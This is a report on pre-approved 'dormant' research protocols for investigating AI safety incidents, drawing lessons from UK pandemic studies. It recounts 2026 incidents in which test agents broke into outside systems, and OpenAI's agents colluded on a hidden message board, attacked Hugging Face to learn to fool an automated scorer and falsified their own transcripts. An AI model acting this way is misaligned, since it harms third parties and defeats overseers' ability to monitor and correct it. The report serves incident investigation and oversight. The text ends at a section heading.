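# Dormant study protocols and pre-agreed plans for investigating AI safety incidents

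## What is a dormant study protocol, and what would one for AI incidents contain?

A dormant study protocol is a research plan that researchers write and get approved before the event they want to study happens. They keep it ready, sometimes for years, and activate it when a condition fixed in advance, called the trigger, is met. Medicine already has examples. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* describes a set of influenza studies that Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded in 2012. The study teams obtained their permissions, arranged data collection, ran pilots where relevant, and then waited for a pandemic.

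Governments, universities and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could prepare in the same way. In 2026, AI systems under test broke into real computer systems belonging to outsiders, and companies and researchers decided how to investigate during the investigations themselves. A dormant protocol would let them make some of those decisions before an incident.

Such a plan might cover AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts seriously against its developer's intent. Most official definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act both apply the term only where harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, also counts near misses. California's SB 53 falls somewhere in between,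 since it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. The wider definition is more useful for research because a near miss can leave the same records as a disaster.

A capability jump is an increase in a model's abilities well above the recent trend or the forecast. There may be no victim or misbehaviour to give anyone an obvious reason to raise an alarm, so a measurement has to trigger the protocol.

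### Neighbouring kinds of plan

A dormant protocol most closely resembles a preregistered study. Researchers who preregister file their hypotheses and method of analysis before they collect data, so that readers can check whether they changed either to fit the results. A dormant protocol offers the same check, but researchers do not know when the event it covers will happen, or whether it will happen at all. They therefore have to keep permissions valid, replace colleagues who leave and revise the plan as the technology changes.

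An emergency response plan, by contrast, aims to stop the harm. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* is about this kind of planning. It covers detecting and escalating loss of control emergencies, and notes that developers' published safety frameworks do not yet share a consistent approach to escalation. Response and research can conflict. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a website that one security practitioner maintains, points out that stopping an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) destroys evidence. Its playbook therefore has responders first revoke the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and shut it down only as the last step. Responders without a research plan have little reason to choose that order.

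An incident report is different again, because it is meant to notify someone. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the clearest account of how it relates to other channels. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote the brief because people often use the three terms interchangeably. The brief defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments that isn't tied to a particular event. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria, and is generally required by a law or an order. Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time, led by the affected developer's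 technical, legal and security staff.

This scheme does not treat investigation as a separate activity. The Forum mentions root-cause analysis, the attempt to trace an incident to the training, deployment or organisational conditions that produced it, as a service that outside consultants may provide during the response. It also warns regulators against setting reporting deadlines that leave too little time to complete the analysis. In practice, investigation is part of all three activities. It has to begin during the response, while the evidence is fresh, and it continues long after the danger has passed. Its findings go into the later reports and the shared pool of knowledge. Largely for this reason, Sidhu and colleagues treat "incident analysis" as a separate function, and argue that what companies monitor and report should depend on what the analysis requires.

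The law has a similar gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and not to alter the evidence, but it prescribes no method, as AI Investigations notes. A dormant protocol could supply one.

### Who would take part, and what they could examine

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, hold most of the evidence. They also have the most to lose from it.

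Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, can themselves need investigating. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's own research systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A protocol that always put the institute in charge would have failed in this case, because AISI would have been investigating itself.

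Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test models or review developers' safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that measures whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, appears most often in the events of 2026. By May 2026, it had documented 44 cases in which agents from the large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. This is standing access for risk assessment, not a plan for any particular event, though it might save time if one occurred.

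Academics could contribute methods and more independence, but they usually start with the least access. How much that matters depends on what evidence there is to examine.

A transcript is the stored record of one run of an AI agent, with its inputs, outputs and actions. It often includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or while it acts. The chain of thought can show an investigator how the model interpreted its situation, but it does not include everything that affects the model's behaviour. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. With the weights, an investigator can run the same model again and examine its internal workings, which a transcript alone does not allow.

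*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) bases its account of AI investigations on this difference in access. Its example is a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted database that the assistant consults, hidden instructions, a model update or a weak check on the assistant's permissions. The company that made the model can test the training data. The financial firm can examine its own logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. A regulator who arrives later sees only the assistant's outward behaviour and has to infer the cause from it, with much lower confidence. A protocol with questions about training is therefore of little use unless the people who write it have also secured access to the training records.

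### The parts of a protocol

| Part | What the authors settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that starts the study, and who confirms that it has occurred |
| Questions | What the study is to find out, and which explanations it will compare |
| Records | Which transcripts, logs and model versions staff must preserve, and for how long |
| Analysis | How investigators will search the records, which experiments they will run, and what result would count against each explanation |
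| Roles | Who leads, who grants access, and who stands aside because of a conflict of interest |
| Deadlines | When the first facts are due, and when the full findings |
| Publication | What an outside investigator may publish, what the developer may remove, and how readers learn of the removal |

Some of these parts already exist in draft, including a list of questions that METR published in July 2026. According to The Decoder, one half of the list concerns the misbehaviour itself: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The other half concerns causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address its root cause. METR expects a full inquiry to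 take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts sooner, so a protocol would probably need at least two deadlines.

Publication terms can matter as much as the research. In an example from the capability side, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could tell readers this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them.

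### The case for preparing

Some evidence of an AI incident disappears almost immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it is lost, in an "order of volatility". A model's working state, which few systems ever save, comes first, followed by the text in its context and the logs. The weights and training history last longest. Investigators should start with the most perishable evidence they can reach. A model behind an online service can also change without notice, after which nobody outside the provider can reproduce the original behaviour. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an individual's early-stage proposal, therefore reserves the first six hours for preserving evidence and leaves interpretation for later. Some evidence can still be available months later if it is saved. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January in transcripts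 it had kept.

Negotiation takes time as well. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and METR reached their agreement about the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, more than two weeks after the attack had ended, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described an independent review by METR as planned. Anthropic and METR later signed an agreement that runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since the parties cannot list the relevant transcripts before an incident occurs. But lawyers could draft the terms on confidentiality, staff interviews and redaction in advance.

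The third argument is that investigators who choose their hypothesis after seeing the evidence tend to choose one that already fits it, and a company under public scrutiny has extra reasons to prefer the milder explanation. Anthropic's incidents show how a first interpretation can be wrong. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In July the company described the events as closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, based on repeated statements to that effect in the models' chains of thought.

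The researchers later ran a better test, in which they restarted the model Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect; the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and writes that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The July search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, also missed a further set with internet access, in which the company then found a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

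A dormant protocol might have prevented the error. AI Investigations had already warned by June that an agent's statements about itself are "artifacts, not testimony". A protocol that required the restart experiment before any public claim about a model's beliefs would at least have held the claim back. However, Anthropic attributes both failings partly to its wish to disclose quickly, and a document alone does not relieve that pressure. The experiments would also have to be ready to run.

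### The plainest doubt

A protocol written in advance may not fit the next incident. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but it concedes that this testing did not anticipate the incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no intended solution within its scope. People writing a protocol would face the same difficulty and would know less about the models.

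The doubt applies more to the plan's questions and experiments, which depend on what the model did. Rules for preserving transcripts, granting access and handling redactions depend on that much less. One option is to keep the questions and experiments general. The site AI Investigations does this because an investigator rarely knows at the outset whether an agent acted on its own, was used as a tool or was attacked. It offers one procedure for all three cases, with five standard hypotheses to compare. But a plan loose enough to fit any incident also gives investigators more room to fit their explanation to the data.

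A search in December 2026 found no full dormant protocol for AI incidents from any developer, safety institute, evaluator or university. Among related proposals, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standard incident response playbooks and joint exercises. The nearest partial template is a pair of playbooks from AI Investigations, both at version 0.1. One covers the first four hours after an incident, and the other covers questioning and re-running the model.

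## How did studies written before a pandemic fare when one came?

When a new influenza strain, A/H1N1 ("swine flu"), spread around the world in 2009, Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) funded studies of it at short notice. Some finished too late to change how doctors treated patients early in the pandemic, according to *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio*. Researchers had to wait for a call for proposals, then assessment and funding, then ethical and regulatory approval. By contrast, a telephone survey of public behaviour that had secured funding in 2008 led to a publication within weeks of Britain's first two cases.

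Clinical trials, which compare treatments in patients, fared worst. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of steroids for critically ill patients that opened two to three weeks after the 2009 pandemic peaked. It enrolled 26 of the 438 patients it needed. At least three trials during the 2014 Ebola outbreak also ran out of patients.

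The NIHR responded with a themed call for pandemic influenza research in 2011. It funded eight studies, the number given in both *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu* (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013) and the 2019 account of the portfolio. *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), the researchers' own letter of spring 2020, gives the number as nine because it includes a study of patients with severe emerging infections, designed by the research consortium ISARIC and the World Health Organization (WHO). That study was ready at about the same time but had other funders. Britain therefore had nine prepared studies when COVID-19 arrived, eight of which were the NIHR's influenza studies.

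### Keeping the studies ready

The NIHR called dormant protocols "hibernated", and the term caused problems. Administrators at hospitals and other research sites kept trying to close the studies because their systems had no category for research that was approved but not collecting data. The researchers had to explain the arrangement repeatedly, and came to think that "in progress, but awaiting activation of data collection" would have been a better description.

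Health care and technology also changed while the protocols lay dormant. PAINTED, a study of how emergency departments should identify the patients most likely to become severely ill, used paper forms while hospitals were moving to electronic records. Quick bedside tests for influenza also meant it might end up studying diagnosed patients instead of the suspected cases it was designed for. FLU-CATs, which tested the rules family doctors use to decide whom to send to hospital, ran on a records system that fewer and fewer practices used, so the team had to add a second one. The designers of FluTEST, a telephone survey, had to consider households with no landline.

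Some teams kept their studies ready by using them. FLU-CATs ran every winter in five to 20 practices. UKOSS, which collects information on pregnant women in hospital, received extra money to study seasonal influenza, and this paid for programming that its pandemic study also needed.

The steroid trial in the portfolio needed the most upkeep. In *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic*, Brittain, Meakin, Childs and colleagues (2015) list the yearly work as checking that each hospital was still ready and interested, reviewing contracts and trial materials, replacing drugs that were about to expire, and keeping the oversight committees going. They call long-term maintenance "extremely challenging".

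### The steroid trial and its rehearsal

The trial was called ASAP, for Adjuvant Steroids in Adults with Pandemic Influenza. Doctors had given steroids widely in 2009, especially to the sickest patients, and observational studies then found more deaths among those who received them. Such studies cannot easily show whether the steroids did harm or whether doctors had given them to people who were already more likely to die. ASAP would test this by randomly assigning patients to a low dose of the steroid dexamethasone (6 mg a day for five days) or a placebo, with neither doctors nor patients knowing which. The main outcome was death or admission to intensive care.

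The timetable was tight. Once the declaration of a pandemic activated the study, the first patient had to join within four weeks. All 2,200 had to join during the first wave, which was expected to last about six weeks, so that doctors would have the results before a second wave. The team held approvals at 40 hospitals, each of which would have had to enrol about nine patients a week.

To save time on the wards, the team decided against a telephone or web system for assigning treatments. Pharmacists would receive cartons of six packs, arranged beforehand in random order, and a doctor enrolling a patient would take the next pack.

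From September to December 2015 the team rehearsed all this at one hospital, in Derby, with sterile water in place of the drug. The trials unit in Nottingham activated the trial on 15 September and ordered supplies the same day. The supplies reached the manufacturing unit three days later. Quality checks, release and delivery took another 25 days, and the hospital pharmacy received the packs on day 28. A junior doctor playing the patient arrived on day 30, as arranged. On the ward, only 23 minutes passed between the nurses hearing of the patient's arrival and the dispensing of the treatment. Lim and colleagues count the exercise as meeting the four-week target, but getting the supplies to the hospital took all four weeks.

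Part of the delay occurred because the only person qualified to release the drug was away and nobody had arranged cover. On returning, this person also questioned whether the bottles would protect the drug from light in their transparent trial packaging, and the team had to get an answer from the manufacturer.

The other main fault, which could have ruined the results, was that the stock control system required pharmacists to log every pack separately. To do this they had to take the packs out of the carton, which could have disturbed their random order. The carton's designers had not noticed the problem, apparently because the stock system was built for trials that assign treatments online. The exercise also revealed wrong contact details, outdated documents and supply agreements without delivery times.

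The team changed the stock procedure and appointed two deputy chief investigators. The rehearsal cost about £1,995, nearly all of it for staff time. It was an easy test because it involved only one hospital and one patient, who came by appointment. Lim and colleagues suggest sending a large group of simulated patients next time.

### What happened in 2020

A coronavirus caused the pandemic, but the studies were originally written for a different infection. The NIHR had asked the teams in 2018 to adapt their studies to other new infections, so the mismatch was not a complete surprise. The table shows the studies' status as Simpson and colleagues reported it in spring 2020.

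| Study | What it was for | Position in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Surveying public knowledge and behaviour | First to start, with no substantial changes; results already informing public health strategy |
| RTM | Forecasting an epidemic's course | Already in use for seasonal influenza; ran COVID-19 scenarios in February, then predicted demand for intensive care |
| UKOSS | Following pregnant women in hospital with influenza | Started; only the infection it recorded had changed |
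| FLU-CATs | Testing rules for referral to hospital | Running, with data from telephone consultations |
| PAINTED | Testing emergency department triage | Running under a new name, PRIEST, after fast review of a wider protocol that took in ambulance services |
| EAVE | Measuring how well vaccines and antivirals work, from linked health records | Expanding to new data, but still seeking ethical and privacy permissions |
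| ASAP | Testing steroids | Absorbed into a new trial, RECOVERY |
| PIPS | Measuring how far infection had spread, by adding blood samples and questions to a national household survey | Not started |
| ISARIC/WHO protocol | Collecting standard data and samples from hospital patients with any severe emerging infection | More than 3,250 patients by 31 March |

Simpson and colleagues conclude that eight of the nine had been activated and that the portfolio was performing well. However, they ran the studies themselves and wrote before most had produced results. Their count is also generous, because it includes EAVE, which did not yet have the permissions it needed, and ASAP, which no longer existed as a separate trial. Still, several teams were collecting data or supplying forecasts within weeks, which few had managed in 2009. EAVE was also useful later, as *Effectiveness and safety of coronavirus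 disease 2019 vaccines* records that its successor, EAVE II, studied those vaccines.

PIPS is the clearest failure. It depended on the Health Survey for England, whose staff visit people at home, and the 2019 account of the portfolio had warned that the study could only work if the survey continued during a pandemic. The survey cancelled its fieldwork when social distancing began. The Office for National Statistics and academic partners then had to set up a new infection survey quickly to find out how many people had the virus.

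Most of the influenza studies could be adapted to another respiratory disease with small changes, because they had mainly prepared a way of collecting information. The UKOSS team, for example, had already used its system to study pregnant women exposed to the Zika virus. Designs tied closely to one disease were harder to adapt. NIHR's list of approved pandemic studies included a drug company's study of intravenous zanamivir, an influenza treatment. That study only accepted patients with confirmed influenza, so patients with only COVID-19 could not take part.

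The ISARIC/WHO Clinical Characterisation Protocol covered any severe new infection rather than a named disease. It set out which data and samples hospitals should collect from patients, and had ethical approval for this. Researchers could therefore start studying a virus that had been unknown a few months earlier, and send regular analyses to the government's scientific advisers.

Because the protocol is so broad, researchers can use it only to describe patients. They can learn who becomes severely ill and how the disease develops, but not whether a drug works. Testing a drug requires choosing a treatment and a comparison, and in early 2020 there was little evidence to guide that choice.

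### A trial that nobody had hibernated

The most important British trial of the pandemic, RECOVERY, was not in the portfolio. It tested several treatments at once in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19. Two sources differ slightly on when it was drafted. Horby (2024), one of the trial's two leaders, states in his sworn evidence to the UK's public inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby*, that his colleague Martin Landray had finished a first draft by 6 March 2020. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the investigators started the draft on 9 March. Horby's chronology is more detailed, and he submitted the draft as an exhibit. Both sources agree that the first patient joined on 19 March, at most 13 days after the draft.

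WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March. ASAP's schedule allowed four weeks from that date, until 8 April, to enrol the first patient. A trial written from scratch was enrolling patients almost three weeks before that deadline.

RECOVERY also grew far larger. It had enrolled 11,303 patients by 8 June, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, including 6,425 in the comparison of dexamethasone with usual care. On 16 June the investigators announced that dexamethasone had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen, but had not helped the rest. The health service in England later estimated that the finding had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. ASAP would have had about a third as many patients, and might have struggled to show which of them benefited.

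RECOVERY's leaders had a great deal to start from, so all this is a weaker argument against preparing protocols than it looks. Horby had applied in February for money to run a trial in China, and the funders agreed to support it if he considered moving it to Britain or the EU. The new protocol used parts of that application and of a synopsis by the trial specialist Richard Peto. Horby describes it as "essentially a new protocol" that drew heavily on the large, simple trials Oxford had run for decades.

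One of those older trials was ISIS-2, a study of heart attack treatments in the 1980s. Its organisers kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum so that busy hospitals could take part. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* describes how RECOVERY followed that example. In RECOVERY, doctors knew which treatment a patient was receiving, so nobody had to make placebos or pack them in random order. Much of the data on patients' outcomes came from records the health service already kept. Most of the four weeks of ASAP's rehearsal had been spent on a supply chain that RECOVERY's design largely avoided.

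Britain's preparation also included a national network of research nurses, health records that researchers could link, and a single route for approvals across the country. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* gives these existing networks much of the credit for how quickly RECOVERY spread through 176 hospital trusts.

It is harder to tell how much RECOVERY owed to ASAP. Simpson and colleagues call the dexamethasone part of RECOVERY effectively an adaptation of their trial, but Horby does not mention ASAP when he lists the protocol's sources. Both trials gave dexamethasone at 6 mg a day but differed in most other respects. RECOVERY had no placebo, measured deaths within 28 days, and could add treatments while running.

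ASAP may have mattered most by helping to keep steroids, an unfashionable candidate, under consideration, because it was a worked-out study with a dose already chosen. On 30 January its leader, Wei Shen Lim, told a government advisory group that he was already amending the trial for the new virus. On 9 March the group's subcommittee on treatments ranked steroids fourth among the options for a hospital trial, behind remdesivir, Kaletra and interferon. Kaletra turned out not to work. No source establishes that ASAP helped to keep steroids under consideration.

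### A trial that was already running

A third kind of preparation, keeping a study running between pandemics, was in some ways the fastest. REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, was set up after the 2009 pandemic in response to the same worry as the hibernated studies. Between pandemics it enrolled patients with ordinary pneumonia, at 12 hospitals in the UK, and its protocol allowed for a switch to a new disease. Its British leader dates the first amendment for COVID-19 to 31 January 2020 and the first COVID-19 patient to 9 March (Gordon, 2024, *Witness Statement of Professor Anthony Gordon*). REMAP-CAP enrolled that patient ten days before RECOVERY enrolled its first and two days before WHO declared a pandemic.

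Even a trial designed for a pandemic needed changes. The investigators had to define a disease that had not existed when they designed the trial, choose an outcome that would give answers sooner, and change the timetable for analysis. The trial initially covered only intensive care because, in earlier pandemics, patients who became critically ill had usually done so by the time they reached hospital or soon after. COVID-19 developed more slowly, so in May the investigators opened the trial to patients on ordinary wards.

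Other parts of the design worked well for an unknown disease. A conventional trial fixes its number of patients in advance, which requires guessing how deadly the disease is and how well the treatment will work. REMAP-CAP had no fixed number. Its statisticians analysed the accumulating data at intervals, calculated the probability that each treatment helped, and reported a result when that probability crossed a preset threshold. When RECOVERY's steroid result came out, they checked their own data on a related steroid, hydrocortisone, and found a 93% probability of benefit, which was not conclusive but provided useful independent support.

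This experience made Gordon sceptical about hibernation. He accepts that dormant protocols "may have some benefit", but argues that writing a protocol and getting it approved are only small parts of the work. Regulators reviewed urgent COVID-19 studies very quickly anyway. It was harder to supply drugs, train staff, build databases and get hospitals to take part, and he thinks a study that is already running handles those tasks best.

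He leads such a study, and his own evidence includes some of the drawbacks. A running trial needs money for years and can crowd out other researchers. Enthusiasm may also be low when there is no emergency. Goossens and colleagues, quoted in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, recall "a low sense of urgency" about REMAP-CAP's preparations before 2020. The approach also needs a regular supply of lesser cases, which pneumonia provides every winter. For an event with no common, milder equivalent, a dormant protocol and occasional rehearsals may be the only choice.

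Official policy now favours a mixture. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* of July 2024 call for more studies that are ready to start, either hibernated or already running and adaptable. The UK Government's reply leans towards Gordon's view, describing a programme made up mainly of studies that run between pandemics, with some hibernated protocols.

### Lessons that do not depend on medicine

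RECOVERY's success does not show that preparation is unnecessary, partly because COVID-19 patients kept arriving for years, so a trial that began a week or two late could still finish. The 2009 steroid trial missed the peak and could not make up for the delay. A prepared protocol is more useful when there is less time to collect evidence.

A formal trigger can come too late. ASAP waited for a pandemic to be declared, and NIHR's emergency process began only when the Department of Health asked for it. By the time WHO declared a pandemic, doctors in Wuhan had been enrolling patients in a randomised trial for almost eight weeks, using ISARIC's data forms and parts of a protocol written for MERS, another coronavirus. REMAP-CAP's team had amended its protocol in January without waiting for a declaration. A sensible plan would have at least one earlier trigger for steps that take few resources,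 such as amending documents and checking supplies.

Approval to do a study is of little use if someone else controls what the study needs. PIPS lost its household survey, and RECOVERY had a similar problem late in the pandemic, when it had been running for a year and a half and was about as ready as a trial can be. From October 2021 its leaders asked the health department for the antiviral drug molnupiravir to test. An expert panel recommended the test and regulators approved it in December, but the department refused to supply the drug until January. The trial enrolled 923 patients for that comparison, too few to rule out a modest effect. Horby thinks complacency or fatigue had set in. An advance agreement on supply, with a named person obliged to honour it, would have been more useful then than another approved protocol.

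The portfolio covered surveillance, vaccination, triage and treatment, but nobody had prepared trials of measures such as closing schools or testing people without symptoms. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of the research up to January 2024, found weak evidence on individual measures of this kind and recommended "sleeper" protocols for the next emergency. Researchers preparing separate studies will tend to cover what they already work on, so someone needs to check the whole list for decisions that none of the studies would inform.

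Of the parts of the plans written in advance, the methods of collecting and sharing data lasted best. The choice of treatment, the type of patient and the expected speed of the disease were more likely to need changing. How far this applies to AI incidents depends on how much those incidents have in common.

Readiness is also easy to lose after an emergency. Horby reports that Britain's research funders effectively stood down the trial platforms built during the pandemic and took back unspent money. RECOVERY's leaders had asked to keep their unspent money to study influenza, which they considered the most likely cause of the next pandemic, but the funders refused. Horby accepts that nobody can afford to maintain a whole suite of trials just in case, but he argues for keeping the best of them running by using them to study everyday diseases. RECOVERY has survived and now studies influenza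 and pneumonia.

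## What did the investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident have to improvise?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI researchers had nothing comparable to the national network of research nurses that British doctors had when COVID-19 arrived. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had four weeks to agree on their questions with OpenAI, work out a method and publish.

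OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that no human had ordered. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had found out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

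### Six weeks from the attack to the reports

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests after an outage |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
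| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 29 July | OpenAI reaches an agreement with METR and Redwood, whose first visit begins that evening and ends on 31 July |
| 5–6 August | Second visit |
| 15–16 August | Third visit |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their report, and OpenAI publishes its own |

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible a week after the attack ended. An earlier event could have triggered a research plan, because OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, although a plan cannot make a company notice an attack sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity in an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's separate technical report, the staff on call advised that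 nobody needed to stop the run.

Both events arguably already counted as AI incidents. If unauthorised internet access had been a trigger, OpenAI could have started saving records, and perhaps called in outsiders, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the right people would still have had to hear about it. When the agents' activity crashed a shared system in early July, the leaders handling the response did not know the message board existed.

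It took another nine days to bring in the outside investigators. A standing contract could have removed most of this delay. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but would not say when it would be released.

By the time the investigators arrived, OpenAI had also shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, which probably limited them more than the lost days did. METR estimates that this model ran about 95% of the agents involved, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, ran the rest. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

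This meant the investigators could not reenact the main model's behaviour by running it again in a reconstruction of the incident and varying the conditions one at a time. They had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written, the same method that had misled Anthropic in its July account.

OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just led an attack. A dormant protocol could have set aside a secured copy for approved experiments. OpenAI would also have needed somewhere safe to run that copy, and its existing test environment had just failed.

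### What the investigators could ask

The agreement of 29 July listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to the behaviour?

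OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions. The other six closely resemble items in the general list that METR had published a day earlier, so the parties did not have to write them from scratch.

The agreement omitted three of the list's broader topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies.

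OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and a summary by METR's co-investigator from Redwood both give the period as 7 to 13 July. The shorter range fairly describes the evidence, because nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later.

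Because of these limits, the investigators could not examine the improvised message boards that agents had been using during training since May. They also could not examine two events after the period ended: agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, and a different unreleased model joined in on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. One OpenAI researcher suggested that agents might have followed one another's requests because the company had trained them to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators could not follow this up.

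METR already had a better list of questions, but to solve the problem, OpenAI would have had to commit to the wider scope before it knew what the answers might be. There is a reasonable case for starting small, though, as METR had recommended. A dormant protocol could have scheduled the longer inquiry into causes at the same time as the short one.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the evidence grew with each visit. The last column of the table shows how much text their analysis software could process, in tokens (words or parts of words).

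| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries | Limit on tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | About 150,000, rising to 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The 1.2 million entries amounted to a little over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split most of the files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

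OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. Such a search mostly finds activity the searchers already know about, though it is a sensible way to trace an intrusion. In its first draft, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting the data would have taken considerable time.

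During the second visit, METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the activity related to the attack was missing from its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of that activity. On 12 August, OpenAI sent METR this result and invited it to come back and study a fuller set of transcripts, which OpenAI had already collected.

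The investigators replied on 13 August with a detailed list of the information they would need to verify that the new set was complete. OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day. The request probably made the results of the third visit easier to trust, though it did not prompt the visit. OpenAI found the new transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, and METR could check how the search worked. Together the two sets contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

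The extra data changed the findings considerably. With only 285 transcripts, the investigators had mistaken "PHASEONE" on the message board for a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was usually the name of an agent that assigned work to hundreds of others. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had, in small tests, successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from the final set.

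A prepared plan could have saved much of the 12 days between the proposal of 3 August and the third visit. Although nobody could have known in advance that a message board would matter, a protocol could have required OpenAI to supply every run connected with an incident, selected by a rule that outsiders could inspect. But extracting the transcripts would have taken just as long unless OpenAI had also organised its records for that kind of search.

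The delay in sharing the message board itself is harder to excuse. OpenAI had made a full copy by 20 July, but the investigators received it late on 31 July, as their first visit was ending. If there had been a standing instruction to hand over such copies, the investigators could have had it when they arrived.

### Missing times and missing messages

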